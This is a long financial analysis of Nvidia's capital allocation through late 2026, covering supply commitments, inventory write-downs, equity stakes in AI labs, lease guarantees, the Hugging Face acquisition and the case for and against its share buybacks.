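When Nvidia has more supply than it can sell, it has to record the expected loss as a cost. This applies to inventory, where the loss is called a write-down, and to components Nvidia has agreed to buy but hasn't received.

The largest recent case was the H20, a data center chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the chip to China. That quarter, Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, about 10% of its revenue, for excess inventory and purchase obligations. The charge lowered its gross margin from about 71% to 61%.

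In that quarter, Nvidia recorded losses of about $3.0 billion on excess purchase obligations, including those for products other than the H20, and about $2.3 billion on inventory. More than half of the losses were therefore on goods that suppliers hadn't yet delivered.

Nvidia (2025) reported in August that it had reversed $180 million, or 4%, of the original charge after selling about $650 million of H20 chips outside China.

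Inventory losses have otherwise been manageable. Provisions for inventory rose to $3.6 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, from $876 million a year earlier, according to Game Industry Library (2025), mostly because of the H20. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia recorded $2.1 billion of losses on inventory and excess purchase obligations combined, or about 5% of its production costs.

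The middle of 2022, when demand for Nvidia's gaming processors fell, is a closer precedent for a fall in demand than the H20 case, in which Nvidia suddenly lost a single market while its other products were selling well. In one quarter of 2022, Nvidia recorded about $1.3 billion of charges, mainly for excess inventory and related orders. The charges equaled 20% of that quarter's $6.7 billion revenue, twice the proportion in the H20 case.

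### If demand falls short

A charge of 20% of revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2027 would have been about $23 billion, less than a third of that quarter's operating income. But future losses could be larger than past ones, because Nvidia's commitments have grown much faster than its sales, from less than three months' revenue in October 2025 to more than nine months' revenue a year later.

The next table shows an estimate of how much supply Nvidia would have left in January 2028 if it ordered nothing more. The estimate starts from about $430 billion of commitments and inventory in October 2026, assuming that the $390 billion excludes inventory, as the July figure did. It also assumes that gross margins match Nvidia's forecasts and that commitments and inventory cover all production costs.

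| Revenue growth in fiscal 2028 | Supply used by January 2028 | Supply left | Time to use the rest at the fiscal 2028 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, as forecast | $241 billion | $189 billion | 11 months |
| 37.5% | $197 billion | $233 billion | 17 months |
| None | $154 billion | $276 billion | 28 months |

If sales grow as forecast, Nvidia needs fiscal 2029 sales to be about the same as fiscal 2028 sales to use what it has ordered. If sales stop growing, it will have more than two years of supply left, and some components may be out of date before it can use them. It could reduce the excess by cancelling orders that aren't yet firm.

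Memory is easier to reuse than a chip built for one country, and Nvidia says its commitments cover both current and future products. But newer processors often need newer types of memory, which limits reuse. Nvidia could also lose money even if its sales don't fall. If its contracts fix today's high memory prices and the market price then drops, competitors could buy the same parts for less.

Management argues that ordering too little would cost more than ordering too much. With gross margins above 70%, each dollar of missing components can cost Nvidia more than three dollars of sales. Suppliers also have to spend heavily on new factories and want to know that the buyer will pay. In November 2025, Huang said a strong balance sheet gave Nvidia credibility with its supply chain, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. If so, part of Nvidia's cash is useful even when unspent,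 which is a reason not to use all of it for repurchases. Debora Shoquist, who runs Nvidia's operations, called the supply chain "a strategic advantage" in the November 2026 announcement.

Outside commentators accept the benefit but worry about the size of the commitments. The May article in Financial News compared the build-up to 1999, near the height of the dot-com boom. In the best-known warning from that period, the networking company Cisco ordered heavily to keep up with demand. When customers' orders collapsed in 2001, it recorded a charge of about $2.2 billion for excess inventory, almost half of that quarter's revenue. A charge equal to the same share of quarterly revenue would cost Nvidia about $55 billion.

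Tunguz counted $581 billion of supply commitments, guarantees, leases and equity stakes in August. Less than half of that was for supply, and the obligations carry different risks. Nvidia pays for components even if its customers are in trouble, but it pays on a guarantee only if the customer defaults. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, which summarizes a Jon Peddie Research article, credited Nvidia's strategy with securing capacity and customers, but said it increased the company's exposure to financing problems and to partners that might fail to pay.

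On the August call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya asked how much of roughly $500 billion in total commitments would require cash in fiscal 2028. Kress defended the supply commitments but didn't give a figure. The filing's schedule listed $87 billion of the July supply commitments for fiscal 2028, before Nvidia added another $111 billion to the total.

In a downturn, Nvidia would probably cut repurchases before it broke supply contracts. Finishing the program on time requires about $45 billion a quarter, which Nvidia could immediately redirect to suppliers. If revenue didn't grow in fiscal 2028, Nvidia would generate about $249 billion of free cash flow over the five quarters at its usual 45% conversion rate. That is slightly less than the program and dividends would cost, even before Nvidia paid for components it couldn't sell.

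## Stakes in customers and other partners

In the first nine months of fiscal 2027, Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on shares in other companies, almost as much as the $61.2 billion it spent on its own. In the same period a year earlier, it spent $4.95 billion and $36.3 billion, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*. Its spending on stakes rose from 14 cents to 95 cents per dollar of repurchases.

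Many of the companies Nvidia invests in also buy its products or rent them through cloud companies. Critics therefore ask how much of Nvidia's revenue is its own money coming back.

### How much Nvidia has invested

Nvidia invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds in fiscal 2026, mainly in AI model makers and startups, according to Game Industry Library. The year before, it added $1.3 billion to its private stakes, according to *Non-marketable Equity Securities*, a note to its accounts. It invested most of the fiscal 2026 money in the fourth quarter, when it also cut its repurchases.

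Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on stakes in the first half of fiscal 2027, an average of $21.2 billion a quarter, which leaves about $15.7 billion for the third quarter. Even at that slower pace, it would spend about $79 billion more by January 2028, roughly a third of what remained in its repurchase authorization.

In July, Nvidia's stakes were worth $99 billion, including gains since it bought them. About $48 billion of this was in publicly traded companies. Nvidia couldn't have sold most of those shares quickly to pay for repurchases, because $36.9 billion of them were under short-term sale restrictions, according to its August 26 filing.

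Nvidia had committed another $25 billion to AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, subject to conditions. It expected to pay $18 billion of this by January 2027, so the third quarter's purchases probably met part of the commitment.

### The largest stakes

An announced investment is often a maximum, and the amount Nvidia actually invests depends on later events. The table covers investments in AI labs, a cloud company and a software company between September 2025 and February 2026.

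| Announced | Company | Announced amount | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Up to $100 billion | The two companies never completed the agreement |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Up to $10 billion | Part of it in a February 2026 funding round |
| December 2025 | Synopsys | $2 billion | All of it |
| January 2026 | xAI | Up to $2 billion, according to press reports | Nvidia joined the funding round but didn't disclose its amount |
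| January 2026 | CoreWeave | $2 billion | All of it, at $87.20 a share |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | $30 billion | Not all of it by late April 2026 |

The first OpenAI plan was a letter of intent, which is normally not binding. Nvidia would have invested $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Five months later, Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round, and Huang said in March that the company would probably not invest the full $100 billion.

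Nvidia's cash-flow statement shows that it spent $18.6 billion on all private securities in the quarter ending April 26, so it can't have paid OpenAI the whole $30 billion by then. Its net additions to private stakes reached $31.0 billion for the half-year ending in July. Paying OpenAI in full by then would have left about $1 billion for all other private companies combined.

Anthropic runs its Claude models partly on Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia described its deal with Anthropic as an investment and a technology partnership, with Nvidia systems powering Claude on that cloud. When the companies announced the deal, Anthropic also agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, so much of Nvidia's benefit would come through sales to Microsoft.

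SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and later went public. Nvidia owns a stake in SpaceX, so SpaceX's share price now affects Nvidia's profit. *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia's stakes in SpaceX and Intel swung in value by $20 billion. A 13F is a quarterly list of an investor's publicly traded American holdings.

### Guarantees for data center leases

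AI labs and young cloud companies often lack the credit rating to sign a long data center lease. Nvidia can help by promising the landlord to cover some of the payments if the tenant defaults. This costs Nvidia nothing at first, but a default can make it expensive.

By far the largest guarantees support OpenAI's leases in Pike County, Ohio, where SoftBank-backed SB Energy is developing a data center campus. Dina reported in mid-August that Nvidia had cut its backstop for OpenAI from $250 billion to less than $120 billion. The guarantees Nvidia signed that month are capped at $105 billion and cover about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment.

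The guarantees take effect as each of nine phases opens. Nvidia expects the first phase to open in fiscal 2029, after the planned end of the repurchase program, so the guarantees shouldn't take cash from the program. If the phases are equal in size, each adds up to $11.7 billion of exposure. A default after three phases could cost Nvidia as much as $35 billion, minus any reduction OpenAI had earned by paying its rent.

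In exchange, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. The guarantees end if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating, and they never cover the full cost of the site. Nvidia can also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts.

As of October 25, Nvidia's maximum exposure under its guarantees was $118 billion, and it had paid nothing under them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Excluding the Ohio campus, its guarantees rose from $3.5 billion in July to about $13 billion in October. These other guarantees are more likely than the Ohio one to matter during the repurchase program.

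### Promises to rent unused computing capacity

Nvidia also promises to rent computers from its customers when they can't find other renters. In September 2025, it agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity through April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion.

Nvidia extended the idea to other AI cloud companies in the second quarter of fiscal 2027. The cloud company buys Nvidia systems, and Nvidia commits to rent capacity on them, typically for six years. If another customer offers a better price, the cloud company can take back the capacity and sell it to that customer. Nvidia's commitment then shrinks, and Nvidia may receive part of the revenue.

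These commitments totaled $36 billion in July, of which $6 billion falls due in fiscal 2028. Kress told analysts in November that commitments to neoclouds, the smaller companies that buy Nvidia's chips and rent out computing power, came to $32 billion. The decline is good news if the cloud companies found other customers.

The arrangement protects the cloud company against weak demand. Nvidia will have to pay for capacity that other customers don't take, which will happen when computing is plentiful and cheap. Nvidia can use some of this capacity for research, but it warns in its filing that it may not be able to use or resell all of it. Unlike purchases of stakes, these rental payments would normally count as operating costs and lower free cash flow.

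Nvidia had also signed about $20 billion of future data center leases that it expects to pass on to other companies. If it can't, it will have to pay the rent itself.

Outside lenders could take over some of this financing. In August 2026, Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with several large capital providers, with the aim of raising more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. The providers would supply the money and judge the credit risk, while Nvidia could choose to guarantee part of the equipment's future value.

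### Hugging Face and other acquisitions

Nvidia agreed on September 3, 2026 to acquire Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The price is $12.93 billion, or about 86 times Hugging Face's annualized revenue of roughly $150 million, according to Estrada (2026). It is Nvidia's second-largest deal, after the $20 billion Groq agreement of December 2025, according to Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion*. In August, Nvidia also made a $6 billion agreement with Poolside, which builds models that anyone can download, known as open-weight models.

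Hugging Face's current business can't justify the price. Spent on Nvidia's shares at $225, the same money would buy a claim on about $620 million of Nvidia's annual profit, at the third-quarter rate. That is four times Hugging Face's revenue, before subtracting any of Hugging Face's costs.

Nvidia expects open models to increase demand for its products, but it could lose sales if developers run those models mainly on competitors' chips. Buying the site where many developers find their models would help Nvidia keep those developers. The investment research firm Morningstar supported this reasoning in *Nvidia*, its analysis of the deal. It thought model builders were unlikely to leave, but saw a plausible risk if Nvidia favored its own models.

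If Nvidia paid in cash, it would have less money for repurchases. Paying entirely in new shares at $225 each would add about 57 million shares, more than a third of the net reduction in its share count in the first half of fiscal 2027.

### How stakes affect profit but not free cash flow

Buying $58.1 billion of stakes lowered Nvidia's cash but not its free cash flow, which leaves out such purchases. Changes in their value affect net income. Nvidia values publicly traded shares at their market price every quarter. It generally keeps private stakes at cost until it sees a sale of similar shares in the same company at a different price, or has reason to think a stake has lost value. If a lab raises money at a higher share price, Nvidia can record a gain on the shares it already owns.

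These gains are why Nvidia's earnings for the first quarter of fiscal 2027 were higher under GAAP ($2.39 a share) than on its adjusted, non-GAAP measure ($1.87). The dollar amounts below are from Nvidia's reconciliation of the two measures, and the per-share amounts are those figures divided by 24.391 billion diluted shares.

| | Millions | Per share |
|---|---|---|
| GAAP net income | $58,321 | $2.39 |
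| Gains on stakes | −$15,936 | −$0.65 |
| Acquisition and other costs | +$273 | +$0.01 |
| Tax on these adjustments | +$2,890 | +$0.12 |
| Non-GAAP net income | $45,548 | $1.87 |

The gap shrank to 2 cents in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, according to Nvidia's release. Net gains that quarter were only $1.8 billion, after a $1 billion loss on private stakes. The gap had been 17 cents in the previous quarter, when the gains included some on Intel's shares, according to Nvidia's commentary.

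Adjusted profit excludes losses on these stakes as well as gains. If a stake became worthless, the loss would reduce GAAP profit but not adjusted profit or free cash flow. Investors who follow only adjusted profit and free cash flow would see what Nvidia earned by selling systems to a lab, but not what it lost by investing in that lab.

### A $10 billion investment that returns as a sale

Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends all of it on Nvidia systems. At a 75% gross margin, the systems cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make. The table gives amounts in billions of dollars and leaves out tax and operating expenses.

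| Step | Cash | Revenue | Profit | Free cash flow | Stake held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys the shares | −10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +10.0 |
| Nvidia pays to make the systems | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Nvidia delivers them and the lab pays | +10.0 | +10.0 | +7.5 | +10.0 | 0 |
| Total | −2.5 | +10.0 | +7.5 | +7.5 | +10.0 |

Free cash flow rises by $7.5 billion even though Nvidia ends up with $2.5 billion less cash. In effect, Nvidia has traded systems that cost it $2.5 billion for shares priced at $10 billion.

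Because Nvidia has promised to return half of its free cash flow, the $7.5 billion raises the minimum payout by $3.75 billion. The deal brought in no cash, so Nvidia would have to pay that amount with cash from other customers, its reserve or borrowed money.

Whether the deal was good for shareholders depends on what the stake is worth later. The next table continues the example, in billions of dollars before tax.

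| Later value of the stake | GAAP profit | Adjusted profit | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 10.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0 | −2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Accounting rules limit the most obvious abuse, which is inflating revenue by overpaying for a customer's shares. If Nvidia paid a customer $10 billion for shares worth only $6 billion, it would generally have to subtract the extra $4 billion from revenue. But the fair value of a private lab is hard to establish, especially when its price depends on the same optimism about AI as Nvidia's share price.

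Real deals are less direct than the example. A lab usually spends some of its money on salaries, electricity and other companies' chips, and often rents computers from a cloud company. That company may borrow money to buy Nvidia systems years before it has collected enough rent to cover them. A $10 billion investment in a lab could therefore lead to more or less than $10 billion of sales for Nvidia, spread over several years.

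### What critics say and how Nvidia answers

The criticism has a precedent in the dot-com boom, when Lucent and other telecom equipment makers lent customers money to buy their products. Many of those customers failed, so the makers lost both the loans and future orders.

James Kisner of Water Tower Research told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" in the same way. If AI spending falls, Nvidia could sell fewer chips while its stakes lose value. Kisner thought Nvidia could afford the investments, but said a cynic might conclude that the company was generating its own demand.

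If the July holdings fell by half, Nvidia would lose about $50 billion before tax. That is less than two thirds of third-quarter operating income, so the loss alone wouldn't threaten the company. The larger danger is that Nvidia would also lose sales to the customers it holds stakes in, while having to pay for lease guarantees and unused capacity.

In the November 2025 memo that answered Burry, Nvidia denied relying on vendor financing. It said its investments were small compared with its revenue, and that the companies it backed raised most of their money elsewhere. In its results that month, Nvidia (2025) quoted Huang describing AI's growth as a "virtuous cycle" in which more model makers and startups bring AI to more industries.

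The argument about size has weakened since then, as purchases of stakes rose from about 3% of revenue in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 to 20% a year later. Nvidia's later arguments focus more on customers' needs. It says AI labs and cloud companies have strong demand but can't get long leases or cheap credit, and that a shortage of sites, power or capital could limit its own sales. In August 2026, Nvidia also said that one lab had driven the buildout a year earlier, while several were now growing at the same time.

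After the board announced Huang's resignation on November 12, Kress answered for the company on the November 17 earnings call (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Kress called returns to shareholders a "super top priority", but also described helping suppliers expand as "a very great use of our capital". Kress said Nvidia would examine a customer's finances and plans before supporting its data centers. This is a reasonable way to screen out weak customers, but it doesn't show whether the sales would have happened without Nvidia's money.

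### How much demand the investments could explain

Nvidia's revenue for the first nine months of fiscal 2027 was about $294 billion, up $146 billion from a year earlier. Its purchases of stakes in other companies rose by $53 billion. Even if those companies had immediately spent all of that extra money on Nvidia's products, it would account for little more than a third of the revenue growth.

The true portion is probably well below that, since some of the money went to companies that buy little from Nvidia, and labs have other expenses. But the $58.1 billion excludes lease guarantees and capacity agreements, which can help customers borrow far more than Nvidia has paid out. The comparison therefore sets an upper limit on what the stakes alone could explain, but not on what all of Nvidia's support could explain.

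Kress estimated that the major frontier labs would provide about 15% of data center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes. That share of data center revenue for the first nine months of fiscal 2027 is about $41 billion, so most of Nvidia's data center sales came from other customers. Yet in those nine months Nvidia spent more on stakes than the labs spent on its products, so circular financing is a serious possibility for the labs.

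The 15% could also understate how much Nvidia depends on the labs if it leaves out systems that cloud companies buy to serve them. Nvidia says in its filing that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words. Hyperscalers bought more than half of Nvidia's data center products in the third quarter and can pay for them with money from their other businesses, but some of their orders depend on labs continuing to rent.

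Three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027. Direct customers include manufacturers and distributors that pass the systems on to others, so a large direct customer may not be the source of the demand.

On this evidence, Nvidia is financing weaker customers whose failure would also hurt its stronger ones, but it isn't creating most of its own demand.

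### When a stake is better than a repurchase

A stake in a customer can cost Nvidia much less than the amount invested, but only if it leads to sales that Nvidia would not otherwise have made. In the $10 billion example, tax at 16.5% reduces the profit on the systems from $7.5 billion to about $6.3 billion. If the lab could not have bought the systems without Nvidia's money, and no other customer would have taken them, the stake's net cost is about $3.7 billion. If another customer would have bought them, the stake costs the full $10 billion.

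A repurchase at a fair price gives the remaining shareholders $10 of value for every $10 spent. Buying shares worth $225 for $150 gives them $15. The next table shows how much the stake must be worth to match each result.

| Portion of the lab's purchases that are extra sales | To match a repurchase at fair value | To match a repurchase at two thirds of fair value |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10.0 billion | $15.0 billion |
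| Half | $6.9 billion | $11.9 billion |
| All | $3.7 billion | $8.7 billion |

The fall in Nvidia's share price by late November made repurchases more attractive relative to stakes in other companies, provided Nvidia's prospects had not worsened by as much. Shares in private labs may have become cheaper too, though their prices change less often.

Other benefits can justify a stake that wouldn't pay off as an investment alone. For example, Nvidia gets terms under which the Ohio site uses only its systems, which a shareholder buying OpenAI's stock could not obtain. If a stake comes without such terms, Nvidia's shareholders could instead take the cash from repurchases and choose their own AI investments, at least among publicly traded companies.

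A stake is less attractive when the company might need the money back soon. Nvidia can stop repurchases in a weak quarter, but it may not be able to sell private or restricted shares, and it has already committed to buying more. A repurchase doesn't protect the remaining shareholders from a downturn either, since they own a larger share of a company with less cash.

As long as supply limits Nvidia's sales, most systems that a lab buys with Nvidia's money could go to another customer instead, so the stake has to be worth its full price as an investment. Extra sales would be worth more in a slump, when Nvidia had unsold components, but a lab's shares would also be most likely to lose their value then.

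## How analysts and investors judged the balance

Analysts disagreed in 2026 about why Nvidia was returning so much cash to shareholders. Some thought the company's growth was nearing an end, while others thought it could pay for growth and reward them too. By early December, the share price was about 40% lower than when the board enlarged the program, and investors had also begun to worry about the company's leadership and accounts.

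### A sign of maturity

Axios explained after Nvidia's May announcements that Wall Street often treats a sudden increase in payouts by a fast-growing company as an admission that it is running out of profitable investments. Such a company may also be preparing for slower growth. As a possible hint of a slowdown, the article mentioned that Nvidia had reported data center computing revenue of $60.4 billion that day, when analysts had expected $60.8 billion. A shortfall of less than 1% in one quarter is very weak evidence of a slowdown.

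Research on other companies gives this reading better support. *Are Dividend Changes a Sign of Firm Maturity?* (Grullon, Michaely and Swaminathan, 2002) found that American companies that raised their dividends tended to become less profitable and less risky over the next few years. *The Information Content of Share Repurchase Programs* (Grullon and Michaely, 2004) found that companies that announced repurchase programs didn't become more profitable than their peers, and that they reduced their capital spending and research.

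Nvidia clearly hadn't run out of things to spend money on in 2026. Its research spending was rising, and supply, rather than demand, was limiting its sales. It was also spending almost as much on other companies' shares as on its own, though those stakes may turn out to be poor investments.

A company can also have excellent projects and still earn more cash than it can invest in them. This was probably the simplest explanation for Nvidia's higher payouts, because its free cash flow had grown so quickly.

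### Paying for growth and payouts together

Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Reuters that the AI buildout wouldn't continue at its current pace forever. But Bourne thought Nvidia was "signaling confidence" that demand would last, and that the company currently generated enough cash to both invest heavily and return capital. The comments appeared in KSL's *Nvidia boosts share buyback by record $150 billion*.

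An authorization is a weak signal because a company can announce one without spending any money. In *The Credibility of Open Market Share Repurchase Signaling* (2012), Babenko, Tserlukevich and Vedrashko found that investors reacted more favorably to repurchase announcements when executives had recently bought shares with their own money. Kress's June trading plan, by contrast, was to sell Nvidia shares worth up to about $84 million at the September price. Executives who receive much of their pay in shares often sell some to spread their risk, so the plan is little evidence of Kress's view of the stock. But it does mean the September announcement lacked the kind of support that made other companies' announcements more credible.

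Hoffman said Nvidia was trying to both invest in AI and buy back shares, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, had to choose between the two. Alphabet had bought back $45 billion of its stock in 2025 but none in 2026 as of late September.

The contrast arises mostly because Alphabet builds data centers, while Nvidia sells equipment for them. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on property and equipment in 2025 and said in February 2026 that it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year. Nvidia's capital spending was $4.5 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027. It can afford large repurchases partly because its customers pay for the buildings and machines.

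Nvidia's payouts depend on its customers' decisions. If Alphabet and other large cloud companies cut their capital spending to resume repurchases, Nvidia would have less cash for its own buybacks. Nvidia also bears some of the cost of the buildout through its spending on supplies and stakes in customers.

### Whether Nvidia could repeat Apple's success

Before the May announcements, analysts saw larger payouts as a way for Nvidia's executives to make the stock more popular, according to Axios. Nvidia was trading at a much lower multiple of its earnings than chipmakers such as Intel and AMD. Mark Lipacis, who covers Nvidia for the investment bank Evercore ISI, compared it with Apple, which sharply increased its payouts in 2016 and 2017. He wrote that Apple's experience "indicates a large capital return program could coincide with re-rating".

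A re-rating is a lasting change in how much investors will pay for each dollar of a company's earnings. For Nvidia, a rise from 16.5 to 20 times expected earnings would have lifted the share price from about $225 to $272 with no change in profit. Higher payouts could cause such a rise by reducing investors' worry that Nvidia would waste its cash, and a larger dividend could also do so by attracting funds that invest for income.

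Apple's history gives only limited support for this. Apple spent about $103 billion on its own shares in fiscal 2013 through 2015, yet in mid-2016 its stock still cost only about 10 or 11 times expected earnings. The multiple rose later, when several other things had also changed. Apple's revenue fell by 8% in fiscal 2016 and then began growing again, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway built a large stake in the company, and at the end of 2017 the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%.

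Apple also had hundreds of millions of customers who replaced their phones every few years. Nvidia depends on far fewer customers, and they could all cut spending at once. Investors would probably want more evidence that its profits would last before giving it a similar re-rating, however much stock it bought back.

### Investing the cash in the business instead

The economist William Lazonick made the best-known case against repurchases in *Profits Without Prosperity* (2014). He calculated that large American companies spent 54% of their earnings on repurchases from 2003 to 2012 and another 37% on dividends. He argued that this left little for developing new products or raising employees' pay.

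Intel is a cautionary example among chipmakers. It spent about $38 billion on its own shares from 2018 through 2020, while its manufacturing technology fell behind TSMC's. Pat Gelsinger, who became Intel's chief executive in 2021, said the company would focus much less on repurchases. But Intel also spent more than $13 billion a year on research in that period, so a lack of money alone doesn't explain its problems.

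In *Are Buybacks Really Shortchanging Investment?* (2018), Jesse Fried and Charles Wang replied to the broader criticism of buybacks. They pointed out that companies also raise money by issuing shares, so total payouts exaggerate how much capital leaves the corporate sector. Shareholders can invest the cash they receive in other companies, including younger ones that need it more.

Nvidia would struggle to spend the whole program on its own research. Doubling its second-quarter research spending for five quarters would cost about $36 billion more, or about 16% of the $227.3 billion left in October. It would also have to find and train thousands of specialized engineers. Nvidia could spend more by helping suppliers build factories, but new factories take years to open, and it already had $390 billion of supply commitments. The remaining alternative large enough to replace the program is financing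 customers, which raises the problem of circular demand.

Michael Jensen's 1986 argument about managers with excess cash is therefore a case for repurchases as much as a warning about corporate spending. His main example was the oil industry. Higher oil prices in the 1970s gave the big producers enormous cash flows, and they kept spending heavily on exploration even when it earned less than investors could have earned elsewhere. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the parent of the department store chain Montgomery Ward, and Exxon a maker of electric motors.

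Jensen predicted that investors would welcome unexpected payouts from such companies. Consistent with this, Grullon and Michaely found that share prices rose more on repurchase announcements by companies that were more likely to overinvest.

Like the oil companies Michael Jensen wrote about, Nvidia had a sudden cash surplus, but it had far better opportunities in its main business. By Jensen's reasoning, the most worrying uses of cash would be purchases outside that business, such as Hugging Face at 86 times its revenue. Reinvestment is easiest to justify when more money would let Nvidia deliver systems that customers have already ordered, and hardest when the company is mainly looking for somewhere to put its cash.

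### Whether the shares were cheap in September

In late September, Nvidia's shares traded at about 16.5 times the earnings analysts expected over the next 12 months, according to KSL, citing the data company LSEG. That multiple was the lowest since January 2015 and well below the 15-year average of 30.

Dividing the $225 share price by 16.5 gives expected earnings of about $13.60 a share. At the 15-year average multiple of 30, the shares would have cost about $409 and the company would have been worth almost $10 trillion. But Nvidia was much smaller for most of those 15 years, and investors paid a high multiple because they expected enormous growth. Much of that growth had happened by 2026, so there was no strong reason to expect the multiple to return to 30.

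A standard formula shows what a multiple implies about future growth:

share price = cash available per share next year ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The required return is the annual return investors want for taking the risk. The formula assumes that growth continues at the same rate forever. The next table uses a required return of 10% and expected earnings of $13.60. It shows the growth needed to justify three prices from the autumn of 2026, first if all profit becomes cash for shareholders and then if 70% does, as in the first half of fiscal 2027.

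| Share price | Growth needed if all profit becomes cash | Growth needed if 70% does |
|---|---|---|
| $225.00, late September | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| $149.30, November 27 | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| $127.16, November 20 | −0.7% | 2.5% |

At $225 a share, investors needed profits to grow by 4% to 6% a year forever, from a year in which Nvidia would earn about $330 billion. That was demanding, even though the multiple looked low. At $127.16, investors would have needed almost no profit growth.

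Nvidia's earnings might not hold steady, however. Suppose it earns $13.60 a share for one year, but investors then realize that AI spending was temporarily high and that $6.80 is a more normal level of earnings. If earnings grow at 4% from there and all profit becomes cash, the formula values the shares at about $113, which is below even the November 20 price.

A low price-to-earnings multiple can be misleading when a memory maker's profits are near a peak. In mid-2018, Micron's shares cost only about five or six times its earnings because investors rightly doubted that its profits would last. Its share price roughly halved by the end of that year, and its adjusted profit fell from $11.95 a share in fiscal 2018 to $6.35 in fiscal 2019 and $2.83 in fiscal 2020.

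Nvidia's own history is the best evidence that a low multiple can be a bargain. Its multiple was last this low in January 2015, when the shares cost about 50 cents, adjusted for later splits. Anyone who bought then and held until September 2026 made about 450 times their money. That result depended on an AI boom that few investors foresaw, so it doesn't show how often a low multiple is a bargain.

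KSL noted that some analysts thought Nvidia's multiple reflected an expectation, which they shared, that profit growth would slow. They were probably right, but slower growth alone doesn't make the shares a bad purchase. The argument that the shares were cheap in September depends on AI spending staying near its 2026 level for many years.

### The price rise on September 28

Nvidia's shares rose about 2% in premarket trading when it announced the $150 billion buyback increase, while the shares of AMD and Broadcom slipped (Moadel, 2026, *NVIDIA Rises 2% as Board Authorizes Record $150B Buyback Increase*). This suggests that the rise had more to do with news about Nvidia than with chipmakers in general.

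The 2% rise added more than $100 billion to Nvidia's market value, though it looks small for an increase in the repurchase program that was larger than the market value of about 84% of S&P 500 companies. Repurchases at a fair price don't create value for the remaining shareholders, so the amount of cash Nvidia planned to spend can't by itself explain the rise. Investors might have concluded that the company was more confident in its sales or less likely to waste money, or they might have expected its purchases to support the price.

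Investors already knew much of the plan. Huang had promised in June to return at least half of free cash flow, and Nvidia was still authorized to buy back about $85 billion of its shares before the increase. Share prices respond mainly to surprises, and the larger authorization was only partly a surprise.

One day's price move is too noisy to distinguish between these explanations. If Nvidia's daily returns had a standard deviation of 2.5%, which is typical of a volatile stock, its price would rise or fall by at least 2% on about 42% of ordinary days. Researchers reduce this noise by subtracting the return expected from the overall market's move and averaging the result over hundreds of announcements, but a single company doesn't have enough announcements to average.

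Nvidia's May announcement is even harder to interpret because it came with quarterly results. Axios said the shares wobbled in after-hours trading, but investors were reacting to the sales figures as well as the larger dividend and the new $80 billion authorization.

The share price is also weak evidence of what Nvidia's largest shareholders thought. Vanguard and BlackRock hold much of their Nvidia stock in index funds, which own it because it is in the index and don't buy more when their managers like a repurchase program. These funds usually sell a few shares when Nvidia's share count falls, to stay in line with the index.

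### How shares perform after repurchase announcements

Many companies say they buy back stock because it is undervalued. Ikenberry, Lakonishok and Vermaelen tested this claim in *Market Underreaction to Open Market Share Repurchases* (1995), using 1,239 programs that American companies announced from 1980 to 1990. Shares rose by about 3.5% on average around the announcement. Over the next four years, they returned about 12 percentage points more than the shares of similar companies.

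The gains came mainly from companies whose shares were cheap relative to their book value, which is assets minus liabilities. In that group, the extra return over four years was about 45 percentage points. The most expensive companies by this measure showed no extra return.

Nvidia would be in the expensive group, despite its low multiple of earnings. Adding its profits and subtracting its payouts since January gives a book value of roughly $230 billion in July 2026, only about 4% of its market value in September. Book value excludes most of what a chip designer has built through research, so this ratio may make the company look more expensive than it is. Still, the study has no direct evidence that shares like Nvidia's do well after a buyback announcement.

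Peyer and Vermaelen later showed in *The Nature and Persistence of Buyback Anomalies* (2009) that the extra returns continued in newer data. These returns were strongest when a company announced a program after a steep fall in its share price, which suggested that investors had overreacted to bad news. Nvidia announced its program when its shares had gained more than 20% for the year, so this pattern would fit a late November announcement much better.

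Other researchers doubted that the extra returns were real. Mitchell and Stafford argued in *Managerial Decisions and Long-Term Stock Price Performance* (2000) that studies of this kind treated companies' returns as independent, although they often moved together. If many companies in one industry announce repurchases in the same year and that industry then does well, their returns amount to a single piece of evidence. After they corrected for this, the evidence was much weaker. Fu and Huang found in *The Persistence of Long-Run Abnormal Returns Following Stock Repurchases and Offerings* (2016) that the extra returns had disappeared for announcements from 2003 to 2012.

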